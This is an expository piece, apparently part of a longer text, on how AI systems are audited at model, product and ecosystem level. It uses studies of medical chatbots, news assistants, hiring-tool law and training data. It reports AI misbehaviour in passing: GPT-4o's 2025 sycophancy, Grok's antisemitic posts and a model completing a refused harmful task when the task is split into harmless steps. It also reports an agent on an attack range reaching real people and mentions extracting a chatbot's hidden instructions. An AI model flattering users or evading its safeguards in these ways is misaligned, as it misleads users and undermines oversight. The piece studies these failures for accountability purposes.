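Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe, which Brundage and colleagues call "non-compositional" safety. A model may refuse a harmful request in a single chat, but help with it when a program splits the job into many harmless-looking steps. An agent attacking a simulated network has no outsiders to hurt, and internet access is an ordinary feature of many AI products, but in AISI's incident the combination gave an agent with an attacker's task a way to reach real people. A model evaluation can also overstate the risk, because strong controls around a model with worrying abilities may keep the actual risk low.

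The fourth error is a "boundary mismatch" in security, in which a company protects its public service well but leaves its research and training systems exposed. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research from at least two leading developers. Neither case, as they describe it, involved a stolen model. But a thief who did copy a model's weights could run it without the filters and monitoring that an auditor had tested on the public version. The auditor's findings about those filters would still be correct for the public version but would not apply to the stolen copy.

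Better reporting could prevent some of these errors. If an evaluator names the exact version, describes the configuration and says which changes would invalidate the result, readers are less likely to apply it to another system. But readers can't learn from a description of a chatbot that its developer has an undisclosed research model or a badly protected server, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company.

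### Is safety a property of the model at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a more radical criticism in *AI safety is not a model property*, which is mainly about misuse. They argue that a model usually lacks the information needed to prevent misuse.

Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the criminal never has to show the model the malicious web page or attachment. Safety training can't solve this, because a request for a phishing email looks the same as a request for a legitimate one. To refuse every phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

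They allow for exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user's purpose and which a model should refuse to make. They originally included intimate images of adults made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person consented. They still think it reasonable for developers to block all nude images, because the public loses much less than if models refused to write emails.

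A safeguard in the model can still be useful when the model lacks context, but it will also block some innocent requests, and a developer has to decide whether the protection justifies those refusals. For emails it clearly doesn't. For detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, a government might accept that the model would refuse some legitimate biologists. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary biology, so full protection would require refusing all help with bioengineering. But partial protection may still be worthwhile if it blocks the few questions that matter most.

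A model's inability to do something also provides a kind of safety, which depends much less on context. If a model cannot plan and complete a cyberattack even with good tools and a large budget, it will not complete one for a criminal who hides the purpose. This protection disappears as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want red teams to give early warning of new capabilities, such as automating a whole chain of attack, so that others can prepare defences. AISI's ranges do roughly this. GPT-5.5's result makes such testing more urgent than it was in 2024, although it does not change where the defences should go. The range had no defenders, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that the danger depends on the surroundings.

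Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this, since they say that testing and training models is useful but insufficient, and that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias than to misuse. They leave overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice outside their argument, and think it makes sense to study models for that problem.

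So their argument refutes the claim that if a model has passed its tests, nobody can misuse it. It does not refute the more modest claims that a model lacks a certain ability or often gives bad advice. When a pupil insists on a wrong answer in the homework app, the model has all the context it needs, so an evaluator can fairly blame it for agreeing.

### What happens when people use the model

Medical advice is a good test of how much an auditor can learn from studying a model alone, because researchers can compare the model's answers with those of the people it is supposed to help. Bean, Payne and colleagues made this comparison in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the UK.

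Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone with symptoms at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could be relevant. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. Each group provided 600 responses.

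When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

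The conversations show where the information got lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when it had the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the loss happened because participants did not tell the models enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. The rest of the loss came later, when participants failed to pick out the good advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and the participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly told to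 seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions from a standard medical benchmark, covering the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much closer to the human result than the 94.9% the models scored alone. But they struggled with different scenarios than real people did, so a developer could not have used them to find which problems to fix. On the choice of action they scored 57.3%, about the same as the models alone, so this test would not have shown that real people did worse.

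This matters for proposals to replace studies of people with simulated conversations. *MedRoundsQA* recommends simulations only as an early layer of testing, which developers can run widely before they pay for human studies. In its comparison, language models acting as doctors questioned a simulated patient in 60 difficult cases and diagnosed 27% correctly, against 48% for resident physicians. A developer could use such a test to find out, without risking anyone's health, that its model is bad at taking a medical history. But a good score would not show that worried members of the public could use the model well.

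The Oxford study has limits too. Its participants were reading about symptoms instead of experiencing them, and its data come from the autumn of 2024. Newer models may ask better questions or explain their advice more clearly, though Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher scores would help real users. Who uses the model also matters. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with access to a language model identified the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without it. The two studies used different cases as well as different people, so comparing them cannot show how much medical training helped, but it does show that an auditor cannot predict how users will do by applying a fixed reduction to the model's score.

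### Two chatbot failures in 2025

Two failures in 2025 show that an auditor could miss a problem by looking only at the model or by giving it the wrong tests.

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on X, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a change late on 7 July to code that fed into the chatbot had brought back old instructions by mistake. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of a post and keep its reply engaging. Grok therefore tended to add more hate speech when a thread already contained it. The change was live for 16 hours before xAI suspended the chatbot's replies.

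If xAI's account is right, an evaluator could have tested the underlying model thoroughly on 6 July and found nothing wrong. But that account may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the previous weekend xAI had published new instructions telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, and that Grok's training probably contributed as well. US lawmakers asked xAI whether evaluations before the May and July updates had shown any signs of trouble (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

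A more imaginative model test might have revealed part of the problem. An evaluator could have instructed the model to be provocative and engaging, placed it in a hateful conversation and measured how readily it joined in. This would have revealed a weakness, but not that xAI was about to trigger it. To learn that, an auditor would have had to examine the live chatbot or how xAI approved changes.

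In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem began in training, where OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery under control.

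Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead. None of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, even though staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI had research under way on emotional reliance. Afterwards the company added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch.

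Better model tests could therefore have caught much or all of this failure. An evaluator can present a model with a foolish plan or a wrong answer, insist on it as a user might, and count how often the model gives in. This test doesn't require access to ChatGPT's users, and the homework app's supplier could run it before any pupil saw the new version.

OpenAI tested the product with real people but did not catch its flattery, because the tests measured whether people liked the answers. People often enjoy flattery, so it may have improved the results. An auditor who moves from testing the model to testing the product still has to choose the right thing to measure.

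Even a good test for sycophancy would miss some of the problem. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. A short test on a model without that memory could miss those cases. It also could not show whether months of agreeable conversation had led a lonely teenager to stop confiding in friends.

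## How is a product audit carried out?

A product audit examines a deployed product as users experience it, including its effects on them. Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages: identifying the harms to investigate, setting the standard, measuring performance and communicating the results. Some audits skip a stage, and auditors may have to return to an earlier one if they measure something unexpected.

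### Finding the harms

An auditor of the homework app could begin with the reports of distress that nobody at the company reads, then talk to pupils, parents and teachers. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people who work on audits and catalogued 390 audit tools. Many interviewees wanted to involve the people a system affects, who can point out problems an auditor would not think of, but often lacked the means. Public databases of AI incidents help a little, but they mostly record harm that has already happened, often second-hand.

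The functionality and impact questions that Mökander and colleagues assign to application audits give this search some structure. For the homework app, an auditor might ask:

- **Functionality:** Is it lawful to offer teenagers an artificial companion? Does the model's developer permit that use? Can the app do what its advertisements promise?
- **Impact:** Do pupils learn more, or only hand in better homework? Does the app help pupils less if they write in a second language? Does a pupil in distress end up talking to someone who can help?

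Mökander and colleagues consider the app's performance irrelevant if its purpose is unlawful or unethical, because it should not be on the market. Auditors need to ask the impact questions both before and after release, because pupils may use the app quite differently at home than in a controlled trial.

### Fixing the standard

One practitioner asked Ojewale and colleagues, "What are we auditing for?" Auditors had plenty of guidance. Almost half of the tools in the catalogue were for setting or managing standards, including 75 statements of principle. But auditors found many of these too vague to apply, and some complained that the more specific checklists dealt only with fairness.

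An auditor has to turn a claim like "the app helps pupils to learn" into something observable. For example, the auditor could require the app to keep to the right answer in at least 95 of 100 scripted conversations in which a pupil insists on a wrong one. That is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether pupils understand the correction. For that, the auditor would have to test pupils a week later without the app and compare them with pupils who had never used it. Many disputes about an audit's findings are really about which of these standards the auditor should have chosen.

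### Measuring performance

*Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 paper by Sandvig and colleagues, proposed five ways to audit online platforms. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) lists them as examining the code, surveying users, scraping, using scripted accounts, and recruiting a crowd of testers. Auditors of AI products have since adapted several of these methods.

**Scripted test accounts**, or "sock puppets", are accounts set up for invented users. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, describes the usual procedure. The auditor chooses a question, writes a user profile and a sequence of actions, has bots or people carry them out, and records what the platform shows. If two accounts differ only in the user's age, a consistent difference in what they are shown is good evidence that age affects it. The drawback is that the invented users do only what the auditor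 thought of.

Running such accounts can be fiddly. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) used them to study the privacy risks of memory in five commercial AI agents. The researchers logged in by hand to get past the checks that keep bots out, then used software to open the chats, send the prompts and record the replies. The companion app Replika rejected pasted text, so the software had to type one character at a time. An auditor could test the homework app's memory similarly, by having an invented pupil confide something on Monday and checking whether it comes up in an unrelated conversation on Friday.

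**Scraping** means using software to copy what a website or app displays. It can collect far more than a person could, but a journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that scrapers "break all the time" and take a huge amount of work to maintain.

**Donated data** comes from real users who agree to share what a product showed them. The news organisation The Markup built Citizen Browser to collect such data, and Mozilla's YouTube Regrets project gathered reports from YouTube viewers. Donated data shows what people encounter, although volunteers may not resemble other users. It would be much harder to obtain from the homework app, because a teenager's late-night conversations are more private than a list of videos.

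**User studies** include interviews, surveys and experiments. Auditors need them because a good answer may not help the person who receives it, as the Oxford study of medical chatbots found.

**Document review** compares what a company has written down with what its product does. For the homework app, the documents would include test results, complaints, the terms of use and the plan for handling failures. Ojewale and colleagues' interviewees warned that companies often leave out details such as the model's version or how they sampled their data. Some companies also want to know a study's purpose before they grant access, which gives them a chance to prepare. One journalist therefore preferred to work from the outside and called inside access a possible "trap". Auditors can also use one method to check another. For example, scripted accounts can test the claims in the audit reports that the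 EU requires of the largest online platforms.

### Auditing the users as well as the software

Auditors traditionally kept real users out of their tests to maintain control, as *Why am I seeing this* (2024) explains. In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam and colleagues (2023) included real users and named the method a sociotechnical audit. It varies a system's inputs and observes its outputs, as an ordinary algorithm audit does, but also varies what the system shows people and observes how they respond.

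Lam and colleagues used it to test a central assumption of online advertising, that people respond better to advertisements targeted at them. They built a browser-based platform called Intervenr and paid 244 people to use it for two weeks. In the first week, the platform recorded the advertisements each participant saw. In the second, it randomly paired participants and swapped their advertisements, so that each saw those targeted at the other. It collected more than 500,000 advertisements. The researchers measured views, clicks and whether participants recognised the advertisements later. They also asked participants how interesting the advertisements were and whether they felt represented by them.

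The targeted advertisements performed better. But participants started getting used to their partner's advertisements within a week, so some of the apparent benefit of targeting may come from familiarity. An auditor who studied only the delivery software could have measured how closely it matched advertisements to people, but not how much the matching affected the advertisements' performance.

The same design could settle an argument about the homework app. With the consent of pupils and parents, an auditor could switch off late-night notifications for a random half of a group and compare the two halves' sleep after a month. Removing a suspect feature is easier to justify ethically than exposing pupils to one that might hurt them. The experiment would still be expensive, and a month might be too short to detect a growing dependence.

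### Why the app may not match the developer's interface

Many auditors send their questions through the developer's application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model directly, and never open the app. This is faster and cheaper, and Mökander and colleagues thought that standard API access to an application should usually be enough to audit it. That may be right if the API reaches the whole application. But an API for the underlying model often leaves out parts of the product. *FORGETMENOT* automated the websites because the APIs had no long-term memory.

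In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how benchmark results differ between the API and the website. Between March and May 2026, they put the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both. They turned off memory and chat history, disabled web search where they could, used a fresh browser profile for each trial, and submitted matching questions within seconds of each other.

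Models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than through the website. Their answers were also more consistent through the API, where two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% through the website. Some gaps were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API on a test of sycophancy. Rankings could also change. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant 92.8% to 91.5% through the API but lost 90.8% to 93.9% on the website.

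Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the website's behaviour by adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions to their API requests. This made the API about as inconsistent as the website but hardly changed the gap in accuracy. The instructions may have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers could not confirm that the companies run exactly the same model on the website and the API. They showed that an API score is an unreliable substitute for testing the app, but did not establish why.

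This is a problem for auditors who want to test a copy of a product. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) consider testing a copy of Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot that requires a subscription. Its underlying model was publicly known, and an auditor might be able to extract its instructions through the chat. They advise running at least a small manual audit of the real chatbot to check that the copy behaves similarly. Given the results of Wang and colleagues, an auditor of the homework app should probably treat that check as essential.

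The gap can be wider in long conversations, and the API doesn't always perform better. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each. Research assistants graded ChatGPT's replies. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and reversed. The sample was small and the graders agreed only moderately, but the reversal suggests that auditors can't apply a standard correction to API results. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) also found that, on health questions, several differences between ChatGPT and the API reversed when the model changed.

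A product's interface and API can also draw on different information. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of shopping advice, found that the ChatGPT interface and API shared no source websites in 60.9% of paired answers. Someone checking the API for biased recommendations could easily have been reading different reviews from the ones shoppers saw.

*Challenges of Auditing* proposes that regulators require developers of consumer health AI to offer researchers an API that reproduces the consumer product. This would let outsiders test realistic conditions at scale, if someone verified that the API matched the app. For now, auditors must automate the use of a website built for people to test the app itself, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company's terms of service may forbid such automation.

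### Communicating the result

An auditor may report to the company, a regulator, the public or all three. Mökander and colleagues want the results of application audits to be public and easy to find, so that customers can learn what the company already knows. A published audit can also name the products that did badly, as *Gender Shades* did in 2018 with commercial face-analysis software. But if an auditor found that the homework app's filter misses plans for self-harm, it would make sense to tell the company first and publish after a short, fixed delay.

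Only two of the 390 tools that Ojewale and colleagues found were for communicating an audit's results, although an audit that nobody can understand is unlikely to hold anyone to account. Even a result that looks clear, such as a single overall score, can mislead, as an international audit of news answers illustrates.

### An example: how AI assistants answer questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC audited four AI assistants in 2025. A smaller BBC study had already found frequent errors, so *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) tested whether the errors were specific to one broadcaster or language. It involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages.

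The organisers chose 30 core questions from real searches by audiences, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", rather than questions designed to make the assistants fail. Between 24 May and 10 June, the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity these questions. After exclusions, 2,709 answers remained, which 271 journalists evaluated without being told which assistant had written them.

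The journalists rated accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising (adding a point of view the source does not contain) and context. For each, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Staff at each broadcaster then checked whether the evidence supported each significant problem the journalists had recorded.

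Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, and 81% had a problem of some kind. Sourcing was the most common cause, with significant problems in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Each assistant's results vary quite a bit by criterion. The table shows the share of answers with significant problems. Its accuracy column excludes misquotations, which the 20% figure above includes.

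| Assistant | Any criterion | Factual accuracy | Sourcing | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% | 24% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 18% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 14% | 72% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 16% | 15% | 10% |

Gemini did by far the worst overall but had the lowest rate of significant factual errors. Its main problem was sourcing, and the study counted an answer with no direct sources as a significant failure. Missing sources are a serious fault for a reader who wants to check a claim, but they may matter much less to one who only wants to know how many countries will host the World Cup. Readers can make this distinction only because the researchers published more than the first column.

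The study has some weaknesses as a test of ordinary use. Each question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which few people would add. Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants may have had better material than usual. The broadcasters also compete with these products for audiences and want regulators to act. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism among the four, but the journalists could still have been too hard on all of them.

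The EBU and BBC also published a toolkit to help developers improve. It describes a good answer and classifies the errors, including ones that a simple accuracy test would miss, such as an over-confident tone or a refusal to answer a legitimate question.

The EBU said at publication that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, 2026, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*). The nearest thing to a repeat is a test by NPR, an American broadcaster that took part in the EBU study, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and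 did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). This doesn't show that the assistants have improved since 2025, because NPR and NewsGuard asked different questions, and recognising a known falsehood is a different skill from sourcing an ordinary news answer properly.

### What a fixed scope does: New York City's Local Law 144

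The broadcasters chose their own criteria, whereas New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, sets the criteria for audits of automated hiring tools. An employer that uses such a tool to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

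The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for categories of sex and of race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The ratio is the selection rate for one group divided by the selection rate for the most-selected group. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women:

- Selection rate for men: 60 ÷ 200 = 0.30
- Selection rate for women: 40 ÷ 200 = 0.20
- Impact ratio for women: 0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67

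If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

A ratio of 0.67 is below the four-fifths rule of thumb, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the audit reports the ratio without passing or failing the tool. The employer can publish the figure and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected applicant might use the published ratio as evidence.

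The fixed calculation has real advantages. Every auditor has to work out the same ratio, an employer can't replace it with a more flattering measure, and applicants can compare one tool with another. It also leaves a lot out:

- It does not show whether the tool predicts job performance. A tool that selected applicants by tossing a coin would have a ratio close to 1.
- It does not show why the groups differ, or whether a fairer tool would work equally well.
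- It says nothing about age or disability, which the required calculation does not cover.
- It misses anyone who never applied, perhaps because the job advertisement did not reach them.
- It does not show how much of a gap is due to chance. With 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women selected, the ratio is again 0.67, but if just one of those places had gone to a woman instead of a man, it would be 1.

The city's rules allow auditors to combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so one employer's selections could be much more lopsided than the ratio it publishes.

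Employers also have a lot of discretion over whether the law applies to them. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). Some of the rest may have broken the law, but some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs did not influence decisions enough to count. An outsider can't tell which, hence the paper's title. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This may be because the tools treated groups similarly, or because employers with worse results decided that the law did not cover them.

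In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city's helpline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

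A broader calculation that included age and disability would have made the published audits more informative, but it would not have led to more published audits. Their number depended on who had to comply and whether anyone checked.

### Do the results last long enough to be useful?

Product audits can go out of date quickly, as Mökander and colleagues concede of any single-snapshot audit. By the time the EBU and BBC published their findings in October 2025, ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Kirgis and colleagues found a sharper change in a model whose name stayed the same. In August 2025, a version of GPT-5 available through the API had shown about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in an earlier benchmark. When they tested the same API model in October, helpful behaviour was more common.

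Auditors can check whether a product has changed by repeating the test with the same core questions and scoring. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), which discusses audits of chatbots during elections, recommends large-scale tests spread over time, with constant settings such as the browser and internet address. Auditors also need to ask each question several times in each round, because a chatbot's answers vary and ordinary variation could otherwise look like a change in the product.

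Detecting rare failures requires large samples. If the homework app mishandles 1% of conversations about self-harm, an auditor who tries 100 independent conversations has a 37% chance of seeing no failures (0.99 to the 100th power). With 300 conversations, the chance falls to about 5%. A single small test before launch would be weak evidence that the app is safe, even if the company never changed it again.

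Repeating an audit can show whether a product has improved. In the BBC's first study, 51% of the assistants' answers had a significant problem, and in the 2025 round the figure for the BBC's own set of answers was 37%. Both figures suggest that the assistants were unreliable, but the drop also indicates improvement. Some of that improvement may have come from easier questions, because the questions changed between rounds and the second set covered fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants tend to handle badly.

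Repeating the same audit also makes product audits somewhat easier to compare. An auditor can compare a product with its own past results, or put the same questions to direct competitors, as the broadcasters did. But product audits will not give a regulator a single ranking of all AI products.

The main obstacle is the amount of human labor required. The EBU and BBC needed 271 journalists for one round and called for faster methods. Automated grading could help. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, a language model's grades agreed more closely with each human grader's than the two humans' grades did with each other. People would still have to check a sample of the grades, since the model might miss the same kinds of errors that the product makes. Auditors would also need to keep some questions secret or replace them regularly, so that companies could not tune their products to the test.

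Sampling answers repeatedly works best for finding faults that appear within a conversation. To find out whether the homework app makes pupils lonelier over a school year, an auditor would have to follow the same pupils for that year, and the company might well update the app several times before the results came in. The findings could still be useful if they concerned something that stays the same between updates, such as the late-night notifications.

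## How is an ecosystem audit carried out?

An ecosystem audit looks at what an AI system affects or depends on. It has no standard procedure, partly because researchers use the name for very different kinds of work. One auditor might run workshops for families, another might trace where a dataset's images came from, and another might calculate how many job applicants get rejected by every employer's software. Birhane and colleagues found that these audits target public services more often than other audits do. *Addressing the regulatory gap* places them among the audits that outsiders conduct once a system is in use, typically with little access to its data or model.

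### Listening to the people a system affects

Many child welfare agencies in the United States now use predictive risk models to help decide which families to investigate for abuse or neglect. Developers train these models on government records, such as earlier reports about a family. Abuse is rarely observable, so the model estimates the likelihood of some recorded event that stands in for it. Agency staff see this estimate when they decide whether to investigate.

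An auditor could test such a model by comparing its estimates with what later happened to the families. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) held workshops instead. The 83 participants included families with experience of the system, agency staff and service providers. The project's web page, CSDA's *Community Perspectives on the Use of Algorithms by Government*, describes the aim as finding out whether the community could inform guidelines for trusted use of algorithms.

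The participants were uncomfortable with the algorithms, and a major reason was that they already distrusted the child welfare system. That distrust is hard to fix by improving the model, because a more accurate estimate may not reassure a family that thinks the agency treats people like them unfairly. Brown and colleagues recommended greater transparency and better communication.

*A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) summarises participants' more specific objections. They thought the algorithms focused on families' deficits, were concerned about bias in the data, and worried that the software lacked context and would worsen caseworkers' decisions.

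The wording of an offer of help mattered a great deal. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020), a set of slides about the research, reports that participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But they saw it as a threat to tell a mother that women like her had a 1 in 5 chance of having their child removed, and as a bigger threat if the chance was 4 in 5. They were completely opposed to mentioning a statistical tool in this context.

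Even an accuracy test that confirmed the 1 in 5 figure could not have revealed that a mother might hear it as a threat and perhaps refuse a visit she would otherwise have welcomed. Chouldechova distinguishes the fairness of a decision from the fairness of the process, the quality of the explanation, and whether officials treat people with dignity. Auditors can learn something about the decision by testing a model's predictions, but very little about the other three.

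This work may not have been fully independent. According to *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022), Brown and colleagues partnered with a child welfare agency to help develop a risk model, and asked participants about scenarios related to particular design choices. This is a sensible way to improve a tool, but it mostly assumes that the agency will have one.

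Stapleton and colleagues worked independently of any agency and asked whether agencies should use these models at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly parents whom agencies had investigated and people who worked in child welfare. Each workshop began with about ten minutes on how the models work. Participants then spent an hour discussing the ideal system for protecting children and the pros and cons of the models, followed by 20 minutes proposing changes. Two workshops were only for affected parents, so that they would not have to speak in front of people with power over families.

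Most participants opposed the current models, which they thought made existing problems worse. They also proposed other uses of data, such as evaluating the agencies themselves, or advising people who must report suspected abuse, such as teachers, on when a report is unnecessary. Some of their ideas required little or no technology. An auditor who asks only how to improve a model is unlikely to hear these objections and proposals.

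But the choice of participants also affects the result. Stapleton and colleagues recruited through their existing contacts, and found 13 participants through an organisation for affected parents. They had few foster youth or adoptees, and they excluded children, whose views might differ from their parents'. The strong opposition therefore can't be taken as an estimate of what all affected families think.

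Workshops also can't establish whether participants' fears are correct. If participants fear that a risk model makes racial disparities worse, an auditor would have to check this by comparing decisions made with and without the model. The workshop gives the auditor a reason to make that comparison. It also provides direct evidence of some things, such as whether people understand an explanation or feel threatened by it.

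In similar workshops about the homework app, teachers might tell an auditor that they can no longer see which pupils are struggling because the homework is flawless. The auditor could then check whether schools where many pupils use the app are slower to offer extra help.

### Investigating the workers behind a model

Developers often hire contractors to label examples for training models and filters. An auditor can rarely learn about the labellers' working conditions from the finished product.

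*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for *TIME* magazine, looked at one such contractor, the outsourcing company Sama. OpenAI wanted a tool to detect toxic text, and paid Sama to have workers in Kenya label passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers.

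The contracts set Sama's rate at $12.50 an hour, but the workers took home about $1.32 to $2. Sama replied that the rate also had to cover its other costs, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax. Workers said they were expected to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. All four interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally. Sama offered counselling, but the workers said it was unhelpful and hard to fit around their targets.

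The payslips are strong evidence about pay. Interviews with four people from a team of about three dozen are weaker evidence about how common the distress was, but they are enough to show that offering counselling did not solve the problem for everyone. If Perrigo had reviewed only Sama's policies, the counselling would have counted in the company's favour.

### Auditing the training data

Dataset auditors have more established methods. Birhane and colleagues list counting how often a kind of content occurs, simulation, critical assessment, and ablation, in which the auditor removes or changes part of the data and measures the effect. Companies seldom disclose what they train on, so many auditors study open datasets and try to generalise to the rest of the industry.

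LAION-5B is an open dataset of more than five billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers have used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. For the Stanford Internet Observatory report *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material.

Nobody could look through five billion images, and viewing or keeping many of the relevant ones would have been illegal. Thiel started with entries that the dataset's own safety classifier had rated very likely to be unsafe. Software then compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, and Thiel looked for further entries similar to the matches. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can lawfully examine such material, helped confirm the results.

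Thiel identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them by publication. The true number was probably higher, because fingerprints only match images already known, and some links no longer worked. LAION, the non-profit that publishes the dataset, withdrew it and later released a cleaned version.

Testing an image generator could not have replaced this audit, because a generator's refusal to produce abusive images would not show whether its developer had trained it on them. Thiel's count does not show how much those images affected any particular model, and it does not cover other developers' private datasets. The audit was possible because LAION had published its links, so a developer that had collected the same images in secret would have avoided this kind of audit.

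### Measuring energy, carbon and water

AI systems use electricity and water, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* suggests that audits may need to include ecological harm. In 2025, Google and the French developer Mistral published figures for the environmental impact of single uses of their assistants. Google's figures are in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), and Mistral's are in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025).

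| | Google | Mistral |
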